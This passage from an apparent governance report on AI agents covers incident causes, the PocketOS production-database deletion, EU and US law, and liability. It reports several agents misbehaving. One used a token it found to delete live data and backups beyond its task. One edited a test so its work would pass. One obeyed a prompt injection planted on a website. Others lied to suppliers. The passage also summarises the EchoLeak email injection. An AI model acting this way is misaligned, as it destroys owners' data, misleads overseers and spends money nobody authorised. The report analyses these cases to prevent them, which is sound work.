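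For the last step, Ezell and colleagues adapt methods from fields such as aviation, where investigators look for a chain of causes. They distinguish three kinds of cause. *System factors* come from how developers trained and built the agent. *Contextual factors* include the task, the tools and the information the agent received. *Cognitive errors* are the agent's failures to notice something, understand it, choose well or carry out the choice. The term "cognitive errors" describes observable behaviour and does not imply that the agent has a human-like mind.

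In the tax case, a system factor might be that the standing instructions did not cover conflicts between a document and a test. The contextual factors were the expired document and the permission to edit tests. The agent then made two cognitive errors: it treated the old rate as current, and it changed the test instead of asking. These errors are the easiest to blame because they came immediately before the harm. But removing the document and the permission to edit tests would be easier than finding a model that never makes such errors.

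In *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them*, Singh (2026) makes a similar criticism of reports that OpenAI's agents "went rogue". He argues that the phrase presents the agents' autonomy as the cause of the breach and obscures OpenAI's responsibility for the conditions that made it possible.

Without detailed records, investigators may be unable to determine why an agent failed. Ezell and colleagues discuss EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let attackers steal confidential data by hiding instructions in an email. Public information did not show whether Copilot had failed to distinguish the attacker's commands from the user's, or had identified them as malicious and followed them anyway. These failures could need different fixes. Even good records help only if somebody uses them, and *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) warns that collecting reports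 does not by itself reduce risk.

### How an agent deleted PocketOS's data

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, its founder, Jer Crane, was using the coding agent Cursor with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026), the agent's credentials did not match during a routine task in a test environment. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. To do so, it searched the code for an access token, a kind of password for software, and found one in an unrelated file.

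Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* recounts how a single command from an AI agent deleted PocketOS's live database and all the backups stored with it. The deletion took nine seconds, and the outage lasted 30 hours, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). Particle.news' *PocketOS Data Restored After AI Agent Wipe* reports that staff rebuilt lost records from payment receipts and email logs. Railway later recovered the data.

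The OECD's summary, which is marked as AI-generated, attributes the deletion to the agent's misinterpreting a routine task. The companies' accounts and the news reports point to several more causes:

| Cause | Kind of factor | Who could have removed it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent looked for another password instead of asking for help | Cognitive error, perhaps with system factors behind it | Anthropic and Cursor |
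| PocketOS kept the token in a file that the agent could read | Contextual | PocketOS |
| The token was for managing web domains but could also delete live data | Contextual | Railway |
| Railway's system carried out the deletion at once, with no confirmation | Contextual | Railway |
| The backups were in the volume that the agent deleted | Contextual | Railway, or PocketOS by keeping a recent copy elsewhere |

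Some of these causes were organisational. gu-log's *9 Seconds to Wipe Production* (2026) quotes Crane as saying that the company would never have stored the token if it had known what the token could do. As in the Replit incident, the customer did not know how much the agent could access. PocketOS also relied on its supplier's backups and seems not to have kept a recent copy of its own.

Crane had an incentive to blame his suppliers, but Railway confirmed a central part of his account. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* quotes Railway's admission that, until that week, deletions requested through its programming interface took effect immediately and could not be undone. Railway has since extended its 48-hour delay to such requests. The delay would have protected PocketOS whatever the model's reason for deleting the volume. Explaining why the agent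 deleted it would require the agent's instructions and full log as well as its written "confession".

### When stop switches and rollbacks fail

A stop switch would have saved PocketOS's database only if software had triggered it within nine seconds. That software would also have needed a rule that identified the command as dangerous, even though the token gave the agent permission to run it. The tax error is even harder to catch because it built up through ordinary steps.

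Noticing an error quickly often matters more than having a fast switch. If the shop takes 200 orders an hour and nobody notices the wrong tax rate for six hours, 1,200 customers pay the wrong amount. Stopping the agent in one second instead of ten minutes would spare about 33 of them, while noticing the error after one hour instead of six would spare 1,000. An hourly comparison of the tax collected with the tax due would therefore help more than a faster switch. Stopping the agent also doesn't correct a wrong rate that is already live, so the engineer has to fix the checkout page too.

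Rollbacks cannot undo harm that has spread beyond the company's systems, such as a leaked password or an email that a customer has read. *AIR* (2026) tests software that detects an agent's failures, contains and repairs the damage, and writes a rule to prevent a repeat. The software responded well to coding agents' failures, but in some of the cases the paper examined, the damage could not be repaired.

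Restoring old data can cause losses of its own. If the retailer returns its database to midnight after a failure at 3 p.m., it loses 15 hours of orders, or 3,000 at the same rate of sales. If it restores only the code, the agent's notes may still contain the 7% rate and lead it to repeat the mistake. The retailer needs separate copies of its code, its orders and the agent's memory, so that it can restore one without the others. It should keep at least one set where the agent couldn't access it with any password it might find.

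Permissions that expire offer some protection against failures nobody foresaw, though long jobs sometimes stop until a person renews their permissions. The retailer should also rehearse the response on a copy of the shop, assuming the live database is gone, and time how long staff take to stop every agent and restore the orders. A rehearsal at PocketOS could have shown that deleting the live volume would also delete its backups.

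## What the law requires of those who build and deploy agents

Most of the safeguards described so far are voluntary. Usually no law requires a company to rehearse its response to a failure, for example, but some uses of agents do carry legal duties. Suppose the retailer opens a warehouse in the Netherlands and uses a second agent to read job applications, look up missing details and rank the applicants for a recruiter. The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, sets many requirements for such an agent and for the companies that build and deploy it, though most do not apply yet. AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the new rules for building AI agents* explains that the Act can also cover companies based outside Europe if people use their system's output in the EU.

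### Whether the recruitment agent is high-risk

The Act applies to AI systems, which it defines as machine-based systems that have some autonomy and infer from their input how to generate outputs such as recommendations or decisions. The recruitment agent fits this definition, while a script that sorts applications by date does not. The Act has no separate category for agents, but the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act* concludes that the existing definitions cover them. An agent can therefore fall under two sets of rules, one for the system and one for the general-purpose model inside it.

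The most demanding rules for systems apply only to "high-risk" ones. A system can be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as the safety controls of a lift, or because its intended use falls within one of the eight areas in the Act's Annex III, which include employment.

In draft guidelines from May 2026, the European Commission discusses a tool that, much like the retailer's agent, scores and ranks candidates for recruiters. It treats the tool as high-risk even though recruiters can override the ranking, because the ranking is a primary input to their decision. The law firm DLA Piper, in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, describes the test as whether the system materially influences the decision. The test is sensible because automation bias can lead recruiters to accept a ranking they are free to reject.

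The Act exempts some systems that do only narrow or preparatory work, but never those that profile people. An agent that assesses how well applicants would perform is profiling them. According to Faegre Drinker's *Draft Commission Guidelines on High-Risk AI*, a tool that checks job adverts for inclusive language is not high-risk, but software that schedules shifts or targets job adverts at particular people is presumed to be. If the retailer's agent also inferred applicants' emotions from video interviews, the Act would ban that function, with narrow exceptions for medical and safety uses.

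The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on what the Act means.

### What each company must do

The Act divides the duties for the recruitment agent between three parties:

- *The model provider* must document the model's abilities and limits for the companies that build on it. If the model is among the most capable and may pose what the Act calls systemic risk, the provider must also test it, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.
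- *The system provider* must manage risks throughout the agent's life, examine its training and test data for bias, and make sure the agent keeps logs. It also has to make the agent accurate, robust, secure and possible for people to oversee, and write instructions for deployers. It assesses its own compliance before it sells the agent, and registers the agent in an EU database.
- *The deployer*, here the retailer, must follow the instructions, give oversight to people with the right training and authority, and suspend the agent if it endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. It must keep the logs for at least six months, tell applicants that it uses the agent, and explain the agent's role to a rejected applicant who asks.

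Breaking most of these rules can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For smaller companies the limit is the lower of the two, so a small retailer with a turnover of €100 million could be fined at most €3 million.

The duties on model providers have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission (2026) gained the power to enforce them a year later. The duties for high-risk systems were also due to start in August 2026. However, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Its preamble cites late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities as the reasons.

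A company that follows the standards can presume that it complies with the corresponding parts of the Act. In May 2026, Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) found that three standards, on risk management, cybersecurity and quality management, were available as drafts for public comment, while most of the others were still in preparation. Even a finished standard may leave the hardest decision to the provider. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the accuracy standard describes how to measure accuracy but sets no minimum score.

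Some agents will be exempt from the new duties for longer. If a provider lawfully puts a recruitment agent on the EU market before December 2027, the high-risk rules will apply to it only after a significant change to its design. If regulators treat a new model as a significant design change, a provider that regularly replaces the model inside its agent could lose this exemption quickly.

### How a deployer can become a provider

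Even if the retailer never buys a recruitment agent, a recruiter might connect the company's general office assistant to the folder of job applications and ask for a ranking. Under the Act, a company that changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes it high-risk becomes its provider and takes on all of the provider's duties. Data Protection Report warns that this can happen to an organisation that did no development. The retailer therefore has a legal reason, as well as a technical one, to control who can connect agents to new data.

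The company that built the assistant may already be the provider of a high-risk system, depending on how it presents the product. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system presented as broadly useful counts as high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses across the instructions, contracts and advertising. Forbidding recruitment in the terms of service is not enough if the sales page shows the assistant sorting CVs.

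If the exclusion is genuine and the retailer ignores it, the retailer becomes the provider and may get no help from the original one. The Omnibus normally requires the original provider to share technical documentation, disclose known limitations and give the new provider access for testing. But this duty does not apply if the original provider clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. The exception is fair to a company that never agreed to support recruitment, but the retailer must then show that the agent is accurate and robust without knowing much about how it works. The retailer would do better to buy an agent meant for recruitment or to avoid using the office assistant on job applications.

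### The same agent in general office work

Now suppose the retailer stops using the recruitment agent to rank applicants and has it summarise meetings, draft emails and arrange deliveries instead. The model and software stay the same, and the provider rewrites all its materials to exclude recruitment and other high-risk uses. Most of the duties disappear:

| Duty | Ranking applicants | General office work |
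|---|---|---|
| Model provider documents the model | Yes | Yes |
| System provider manages risks, tests accuracy, designs for oversight and registers the agent | From December 2027 | No |
| Retailer assigns trained overseers, monitors the agent and keeps its logs | From December 2027 | No |
| Retailer informs applicants and explains decisions | From December 2027 | No |
| System provider reports serious incidents | From December 2027 | No |
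| System provider makes sure people know they are dealing with AI | Yes, if the agent deals with them directly | Yes, if the agent deals with them directly |
| Both companies help their staff to understand AI | Yes | Yes |
| Both companies obey data protection law when they handle personal data | Yes | Yes |

The duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI has applied since August 2026. According to Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update*, it covers AI agents, chatbots and voice assistants, but not automatic replies that follow fixed rules. If an agent writes directly to a supplier, the agent's provider may have to design it to identify itself as AI. The Act originally also required companies to ensure that their staff had a sufficient understanding of AI, but since the Omnibus they only have to take measures to support that understanding, without guaranteeing any particular level.

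These differences make sense for protecting people from unfair decisions. An unfair ranking can keep someone from getting a job, and the applicant cannot inspect it. But the Act's categories depend little on what actions an agent can take, so the retailer's coding agent, which can change the live shop, would probably not be high-risk either. On the facts the companies reported, the same is true of the agents that deleted the databases at Replit and PocketOS.

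### Where the Act fits agents badly

Whether an agent is high-risk depends largely on its intended purpose, which can be hard to pin down even for simpler software. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a March 2023 study by the appliedAI Initiative in which experts could not clearly classify nearly 40% of 106 uses of AI. The study predates the final Act and the Commission's guidelines, so the share may be lower now. But it covered AI in general, and the share may be higher for agents because one agent can have many uses. Gardhouse and colleagues ask whether an agent that trains employees on the job counts as part of a vocational training institution, which would make it high-risk. An agent that analyses leases could also become high-risk if someone uses it to evaluate evidence for a court.

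The Act's accuracy requirement is also hard to apply to agents. A provider can test whether software recognises a photograph correctly, but there is no agreed correct order for an agent to put 500 job applicants in. The provider could compare the agent's ranking with those of experienced recruiters, but the agent would then score well for copying their biases. Gardhouse and colleagues think the Act's robustness requirement suits agents better, because it concerns whether a system keeps working as conditions change. They object, however, that the Act explains robustness mostly in terms of technical faults and backup systems. An agent may pursue its goal in an unintended way without having a technical fault.

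The rules on oversight also divide the work unevenly between provider and deployer. Article 14 requires the provider to design the agent so that overseers can understand its output, override it, stop it safely and stay aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign competent people and monitor the agent. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that Article 26 does not clearly require the deployer to use the oversight measures the provider designed. On that reading, the retailer could buy an agent with an approval step before each rejection, appoint a trained recruiter, and leave the step switched off without clearly breaching the article.

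Their reading is plausible but not the only one. Article 26 also requires deployers to follow the instructions for use, and refers to their freedom to organise their resources "for the purpose of implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider". That wording suggests deployers are expected to implement the measures but can choose how. A provider can reduce the doubt by making the approval step an explicit condition in its instructions.

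Another gap concerns the companies that supply an agent's tools. Suppose the recruitment agent uses another company's search tool to find applicants' professional profiles, and the tool confuses two people with the same name. The tool's publisher is neither the model provider nor the system provider, and Gardhouse and colleagues point out that the Act relies mostly on contracts to deal with such suppliers.

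The Omnibus strengthens this arrangement. A supplier of tools for a high-risk system must agree in writing with the system provider on the information, access and help the provider needs, and breaking this rule can now lead to a fine. But the rule does not cover tools offered to the public under a free and open-source licence, as many agent tools are, and it does not apply when the agent does ordinary office work.

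Finally, some protections apply only to certain deployers. Before using certain high-risk systems, public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that assess creditworthiness or price life and health insurance must study how those systems could affect people's fundamental rights. Most private employers do not have to, so the retailer can rank job applicants without such a study.

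### Whether the Act can adapt

The opposite view is that broad rules have an advantage when technology changes quickly, because a law that defined agents precisely in 2024 might already be out of date. *Governing AI Agents Under the EU AI Act* (Staes-Polet, 2025) argues that the Act covers agents through its rules for both models and systems, and places duties on companies throughout the supply chain. The Commission can also add new uses to Annex III after an annual review, without a new law. In principle, it could add some of the work that coding agents do if that work proved dangerous enough to people's health, safety or rights.

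The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, is the strongest support for this view. The code explains how providers of the most capable models can meet their duties, and 24 companies have signed it, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google but not Meta. Providers must test how a model behaves when it has tools and can take a series of actions. They must also consider its autonomy and its ability to evade human oversight, monitor it for problems after release, and hold it back if the risk is unacceptable. Because the code refers to the "state of the art" instead of prescribing particular tests, providers must update their methods as agents improve. Gardhouse and colleagues, who criticise most of the Act's response to agents, consider this part comparatively comprehensive and adaptive.

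The same flexibility leaves many choices to providers. The code suggests safeguards for agents, such as ways to identify them and monitor incidents, but requires none of them. Its legal effect is also limited. The European Union states in the preamble to the Omnibus that codes of practice do not grant a presumption of compliance, although Gardhouse and colleagues write that following the code creates one. Providers can still rely on the code to demonstrate that they meet their duties.

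The code also does little to address the retailer's problems. Every signatory with a model in the top category must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. These don't include an unfair ranking of warehouse applicants or a wrong tax rate. Providers must also look for other risks, but only those that are specific to the most capable models and could affect the EU on a large scale.

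The Commission has so far made few changes specifically for agents. It calls its views preliminary and has invited bids for work on testing agents' safety and security. The Omnibus mentions "Agentic AI" only in a list of technologies that helps authorities record which systems an outside assessor is qualified to examine. The listing creates no new duty for companies that build or use agents.

The Act can therefore adapt fastest at the level of the model. It also sets out solid duties for agents with a listed use, such as recruitment, and better standards could fix some of the faults in those duties. It has much less to adapt for agents that do ordinary work with dangerous permissions, because its main duties don't apply to them.

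### State laws for large developers in the United States

Three American states avoid the problem of intended purpose by placing duties on the developer. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenues above $500 million have the most duties, including publishing a framework for how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It also protects employees who report such dangers.

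New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it requires developers with revenues above $500 million to publish safety frameworks. They will have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation.

Illinois's SB 315 is similar and takes effect at the same time. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require large developers to undergo annual independent audits, starting in 2028. In California and New York, which have no such requirement, a retailer that wants to know whether a model provider follows its published framework has to rely mainly on the provider's own account and on regulators.

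None of the three laws would apply to the retailer, which trains no models, or to a small company that builds a recruitment agent on someone else's model. They do not require a deployer to limit permissions, keep logs, appoint a reviewer or tell anyone when an agent deletes a database. The published frameworks may help a deployer choose a provider that takes extreme risks seriously, but they are a poor guide to whether that provider's model will rank applicants fairly or follow a refund policy.

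Other American laws do cover employers. New York City requires an independent bias audit of some automated hiring tools, and a separate Illinois law, in force since January 2026, prohibits discriminatory uses of AI in hiring and requires employers to disclose that they use it. As in the EU, there are specific rules for an employer that uses an agent to judge applicants, but there may be none for a company that lets an agent change its live database.

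### Data protection

Data protection law fills part of this gap because it applies to any agent that handles personal data, whatever the agent's purpose. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already covers both the recruitment agent and the office assistant. The retailer normally decides why and how the agent uses applicants' data, which makes it the "controller", the party mainly responsible. It needs a legal basis for using the data, must limit them to what the purpose requires, and cannot freely reuse them for something else.

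Agents make each of these rules harder to follow. Suppose a former employee applies for the warehouse job, and the agent also has access to the company's old emails. Without being told to look for it, the agent finds a message about her back injury and ranks her lower. The retailer lawfully received that message to arrange sick leave, but using it to judge her application is a different purpose, and health data have extra protection. In the Singaporean trial, agents filling in assistance forms also used personal details that the task did not require.

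The GDPR requires companies to assess the risks before they process personal data in ways likely to endanger people's rights, and the recruitment agent would almost certainly need such an assessment. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the assessment works best when a company knows in advance which data it will use and why. An agent that chooses its own sources can make the assessment wrong within a day. The retailer can update the assessment often, but restricting the agent to the application files would do more to keep it accurate. Least privilege is therefore a way to comply with data protection law as well as a security measure.

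The GDPR also restricts decisions that software makes alone and that significantly affect someone. This rule may apply even if a recruiter makes the final choice. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The same reasoning could apply to recruitment. If 500 people apply and the recruiter reads only the top 20 applications on the list, the agent has in effect rejected the other 480. The retailer could have recruiters assess the lower-ranked applications too, but this would take much of the time the agent was meant to save. The UK has relaxed its version of the rule. It now allows most such decisions if people can learn about them, challenge them and ask for a person to intervene, although decisions based on sensitive data remain more restricted.

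Regulators are still working out how these rules apply to agents. In July 2026, the CNIL, France's data protection authority, published a joint note with the country's AI and Digital Council. According to the law blog Inside Global Tech, the note identifies where agents may be difficult to reconcile with the GDPR and suggests legal and technical measures, but does not set firm expectations or promise further guidance. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office says in *ICO tech futures: Agentic AI* (2026) that organisations remain responsible for how the agents they build or use handle personal data. It warns that companies may define an agent's purpose too broadly because they want to leave room for other uses, and that it can be hard to tell which company in the supply chain is responsible for what.

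Some duties can also conflict. Investigators need complete logs to explain a failure, and the AI Act will require the retailer to keep the recruitment agent's logs for at least six months. But under the GDPR, the retailer should not keep personal data longer than it needs them. It can record which files the agent opened and what the agent did, store the applicants' details separately with tighter access controls, and set a date for deleting those details.

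### Which failures a company must report

The laws differ in who has to report a failure and how quickly:

| Law or code | Who reports | What they report | Deadline after learning of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | System provider | Serious harm to people, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for the most widespread breaches and for critical infrastructure |
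| EU code of practice | Provider of a model with systemic risk | Serious incidents involving the model | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| SB 53 | Developer of a model above the computing threshold | Critical safety incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury |
| RAISE Act | Large developer | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours |
| GDPR | Controller, usually the deployer | Breaches of personal data, unless they are unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours |

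Suppose it is 2028 and the retailer finds that the recruitment agent has ranked women lower than equally qualified men. This may break discrimination law, which protects a fundamental right, so the retailer must immediately inform the system provider and then the authorities. The provider must investigate and report the incident within 15 days. If the agent has also emailed applicants' CVs to the wrong people, the retailer must tell the data protection authority within 72 hours. The retailer should therefore find out on the first day whether a failure involves personal data.

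The AI Act requires a system provider to report an incident once it has established a link between the incident and its system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. Gardhouse and colleagues expect such links to be difficult to establish for agents. The low rankings might come from the model, the instructions, a search tool or the retailer's past hiring records, and different companies hold the evidence. They add that the Act does not specifically require the provider to report what its investigation found. Other companies that use the same model or tool may therefore never learn what went wrong.

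If the agent is not high-risk, the AI Act does not require the retailer or the system provider to report the agent's failures. If the retailer's coding agent charged thousands of customers the wrong sales tax, none of the laws in the table would require the retailer to report it, although tax and consumer law might.

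## Settling who pays when an agent causes harm

A failure that nobody has to report can still leave someone with a large bill. Suppose the retailer uses a third agent to buy stock, and an employee asks it to order whatever the shop needs for winter. The agent reads a product review site where a stranger has planted a warning to purchasing agents that patio heaters will sell out by midnight. It orders 1,000 heaters at $50 each from a wholesaler. Nobody at the shop wanted them, but the wholesaler doesn't know about the planted warning and sends an invoice for $50,000.

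The retailer first needs to know whether the order binds it. If it does, the retailer will want to recover the money from the system provider that built the agent.

### Whether the order binds the retailer

The order probably binds the retailer. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that almost every US state has adopted, allows software to form a contract even if no person reviewed the order. The retailer also gave the agent access to its account with the wholesaler, so the wholesaler could reasonably treat the agent's orders as the retailer's own. An internal rule limiting orders to $5,000 would not help the retailer if nobody had told the wholesaler about it.

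The retailer could argue that the order was a mistake, but courts seldom release a company from a contract on that ground unless the other side knew of the mistake or helped to cause it. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), software had bought cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market price after a fault at the exchange, and the exchange reversed the trades. Singapore's Court of Appeal held that the exchange was wrong to do so, because the programmer of the seller's software had not known of any mistake.

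That software followed fixed rules, so its programmer's knowledge was a sensible guide. The programmer's knowledge is less useful when a language model decides what to buy. But if the wholesaler's system accepts orders automatically and nobody there noticed anything odd, a court could well reach the same result. The retailer would have a better case if a salesperson shipped the order after seeing that a shop that normally buys 20 heaters had ordered 1,000. If the wholesaler itself had planted the sentence, the retailer could probably cancel the order for misrepresentation.

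A binding order may cost the retailer less than the full $50,000. If the retailer cancels before delivery and the wholesaler resells the heaters for $45,000, the wholesaler can normally claim only the $5,000 difference plus its expenses. If the retailer has to take the heaters and can resell them for only $20,000, it loses $30,000.

An early ruling on a chatbot also supports holding companies to what their software tells outsiders. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline's chatbot had told Jake Moffatt, who booked flights after a grandmother's death, that passengers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying a ticket. Another page on the airline's website ruled out applications after travel, and Air Canada refused the refund. It argued that it was not liable for information from its agents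 or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal rejected this argument, found that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the chatbot, and ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

The decision is a weak precedent. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it a low-level ruling with only superficial analysis. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked and no copy of the contract terms it relied on. The airline's liability also depended on the tribunal's finding that it had failed to take reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, so a company with good evidence of testing might have won. The wholesaler is in a stronger position than Moffatt was, because someone who sues to enforce a contract does not have to prove carelessness.

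### Agency law and its limits

If an employee had ordered the heaters, a court would turn to agency law, the rules for people who act on someone else's behalf and under their control. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential 2006 summary of US law, a computer program is a tool of whoever uses it and cannot be an agent in the legal sense. Deborah DeMott, the legal scholar who led the drafting, compared such programs at the time to a typewriter, a calculator or a fax machine.

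Kolt (2026) argues in *Governing AI Agents* that comparisons between AI agents and simple machines are out of date, because AI agents use discretion and can deceive people. He uses agency law to identify problems and possible solutions, without claiming that it applies to AI agents directly. One problem is ambiguous authority. For example, the instruction "Order whatever the shop needs for winter" doesn't specify the product, quantity or price. Under agency law, a human agent should interpret such an instruction reasonably and sometimes ask what it means. Kolt suggests training AI agents to be uncertain about what their users want, so that the agents ask more often.

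Other parts of agency law are poorly suited to AI agents because they rely on the threat of dismissal or damages, which can make an employee careful but cannot deter software. Kolt argues that incentives, monitoring and enforcement may all fail with agents that act very fast and make decisions nobody can interpret.

Under agency law, a company's liability for someone who acts on its behalf often depends on how much control it has over that person. If courts applied this rule unchanged to AI agents, the retailer could reduce its liability by supervising its agent less. Kolt prefers another rule from the *Restatement*, which makes a company liable for negligence in selecting, training or supervising an agent. Under a similar rule for AI, the retailer could be at fault for giving an untested agent an unlimited budget.

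Desai and Riedl (2026) are more optimistic. In their view, modern software design addresses several of agency law's concerns, arguably more strongly than the legal discipline of a human agent does. For example, an employee can ignore a $5,000 limit and face the consequences later, while a purchasing system can reject any order above the limit.

### Agents without intentions

Some legal claims depend on what a person knew or intended. Suppose the purchasing agent lies to a supplier about a rival's prices, much as the agents in Andon Labs' simulated business did, and nobody at the retailer knows. The supplier would struggle to prove fraud, which normally requires a person to have lied knowingly or recklessly.

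Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, want to prevent companies from escaping liability in this way. They would have courts apply objective standards, which compare conduct with what a reasonable person would have done, regardless of what the software "meant". The people who design, deploy and use the AI would be responsible for meeting these standards, and replacing a human agent with an AI agent would not lower the level of care required. If a human buyer would have been careless to order 1,000 heaters because of one sentence on a website, the retailer could not defend the order by saying that an AI placed it.

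Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, instead propose factors for deciding when a court should treat an AI's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose, without making the AI a legal person. This could let the supplier claim fraud, but courts would have to judge whether the software had pursued something like a plan. Ayres and Balkin's standard avoids that difficult inquiry, but a judge applying it would still have to decide whether the retailer, the system provider or both had failed to meet it.

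The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* summarises an article by Maarten Herbosch, a legal scholar at KU Leuven, who argues that AI agents do not require fundamental changes to the law. The heater order partly supports him. Ordinary contract law can probably decide whether the retailer owes the wholesaler, but it is harder to divide the loss among the companies that built and used the agent.

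### Negligence and defective products

A negligence claim against the system provider would depend on whether the provider had taken reasonable care. US courts sometimes use a formula from a 1947 opinion by Judge Learned Hand, under which omitting a precaution is negligent if the precaution costs less than the average harm it would prevent. Suppose the provider's agents cause one $50,000 loss a year across all its customers. Requiring approval for unusually large orders would cost $10,000 a year and prevent four in five of these losses. This would save an average of $40,000 a year, so omitting the check would be negligent under the formula.

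The provider might reply that it could not have foreseen this particular sentence on this website. Yao (2026) points out in *Acting with AI* that an agent may cause harm in a way that the user did not fully choose and the developer did not specifically foresee. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on personal injuries, argues that developers should not escape liability because the chain of events was novel or obscure. This argument is convincing in the heater case, because developers know about prompt injection even if they cannot predict an attacker's wording.

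Strict liability would make the provider pay even if it had taken reasonable care. With the approval check in place, one loss in five still happens, at an average cost of $10,000 a year. Strict liability would shift that cost to the provider from customers, who bear it under a negligence rule. Most American courts apply something close to a negligence test to faulty product designs, even though product liability law is often called strict. They ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have been safer.

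Courts are also still deciding when software counts as a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over a Character.AI chatbot to proceed, but the parties later agreed to settle.

A more basic obstacle for the retailer is that, in most US states, a company that loses only money because of a product it bought usually has to rely on its contract and cannot sue for negligence or a defect. The retailer's claim could therefore fail even if the provider had been careless.

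The European Union's new Product Liability Directive would not help the retailer either. It applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it explicitly covers software, including AI. Manufacturers are liable for defects without proof of fault, and they cannot use a contract to exclude this liability. But only individuals can claim, and only for injury, damage to property or loss of data, excluding property and data used solely for work. A company therefore could not claim for 1,000 unwanted heaters, though a family might have a claim if a defective home assistant deleted their photographs. The European Commission also proposed a directive to make negligence claims over AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

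Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI cannot avoid liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This would rule out an argument like Air Canada's. Defendants can still argue that they did not cause the harm, could not have foreseen it or share the fault with someone else, so the retailer and the provider can each blame the other.

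### Proving what caused the order

Under the usual test of cause, a defendant's mistake caused the harm if the harm would not have happened without it. Several people's actions can meet this test at once. The order might not have happened if the stranger had not planted the sentence, if the model had ignored it, if the provider had built in an approval step, if the retailer had set a spending limit, or if the employee had asked for 20 coats.

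Randomness makes the test harder to apply. Suppose an expert replays the case 100 times, and the agent orders the heaters in 30 runs. With a better filter that the provider could have installed, it orders them in 20. The filter would have prevented ten of the 30 bad orders, so there is about a 33% chance that it would have prevented the real one. A civil court normally requires more than 50%, so the retailer would lose. If the filter had cut the bad orders to ten, the chance would be about 67%, and the retailer would win on this point.

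This calculation assumes that the filter prevents only bad orders and that the replay matches the original conditions. It also shows a weakness in the legal test, because a provider could leave out several safeguards that each prevent a third of the harm, and a claimant who challenged them one at a time might never prove that any of them would have made the difference. The effect of a fixed limit is much easier to prove. Software that rejects every order above $5,000 would have stopped this one in all 100 runs, which may count against the retailer if it could have set that limit itself.

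Evidence can also be hard to obtain. Kolt notes that agents can record their actions in more detail than people do, but that outsiders know little about how companies design and test the leading models. The EU directive partly addresses this for individuals. A court can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that the defect or link is likely.

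Kolt would assign liability according to who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to repair it. Either the retailer or the system provider could easily have limited large orders. The model provider could have trained the model to resist such text better, but it did not know what the shop needed. The stranger is most to blame but may be impossible to find. Under this approach, the retailer and the system provider would bear most of the loss, in shares that depend on who controlled the spending limit.

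### What the supply contract covers

A contract between the retailer and the system provider can settle those shares in advance. Software suppliers commonly limit their liability to the fees a customer has paid over the previous year. If the agent costs $1,000 a month, the limit is $12,000. Even if the provider admitted full responsibility for the $30,000 loss, the retailer would bear $18,000 of it.

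In a letter to the AI company Perplexity, Amazon (2025) alleged that Perplexity's terms gave the company broad rights to collect customers' passwords and payment details while disclaiming any responsibility for data security. Amazon was about to sue Perplexity, so its reading is not neutral, but deployers should check an agent's terms for this combination before connecting it to their accounts.

The retailer would do better to negotiate a few specific promises than to demand unlimited liability. The provider could promise that the agent will never exceed a spending limit the retailer sets, and accept a higher cap on damages if the agent does. It could also agree to announce model changes in advance and hand over its logs after an incident. The retailer would keep the risk of choosing a bad limit or giving a vague instruction.

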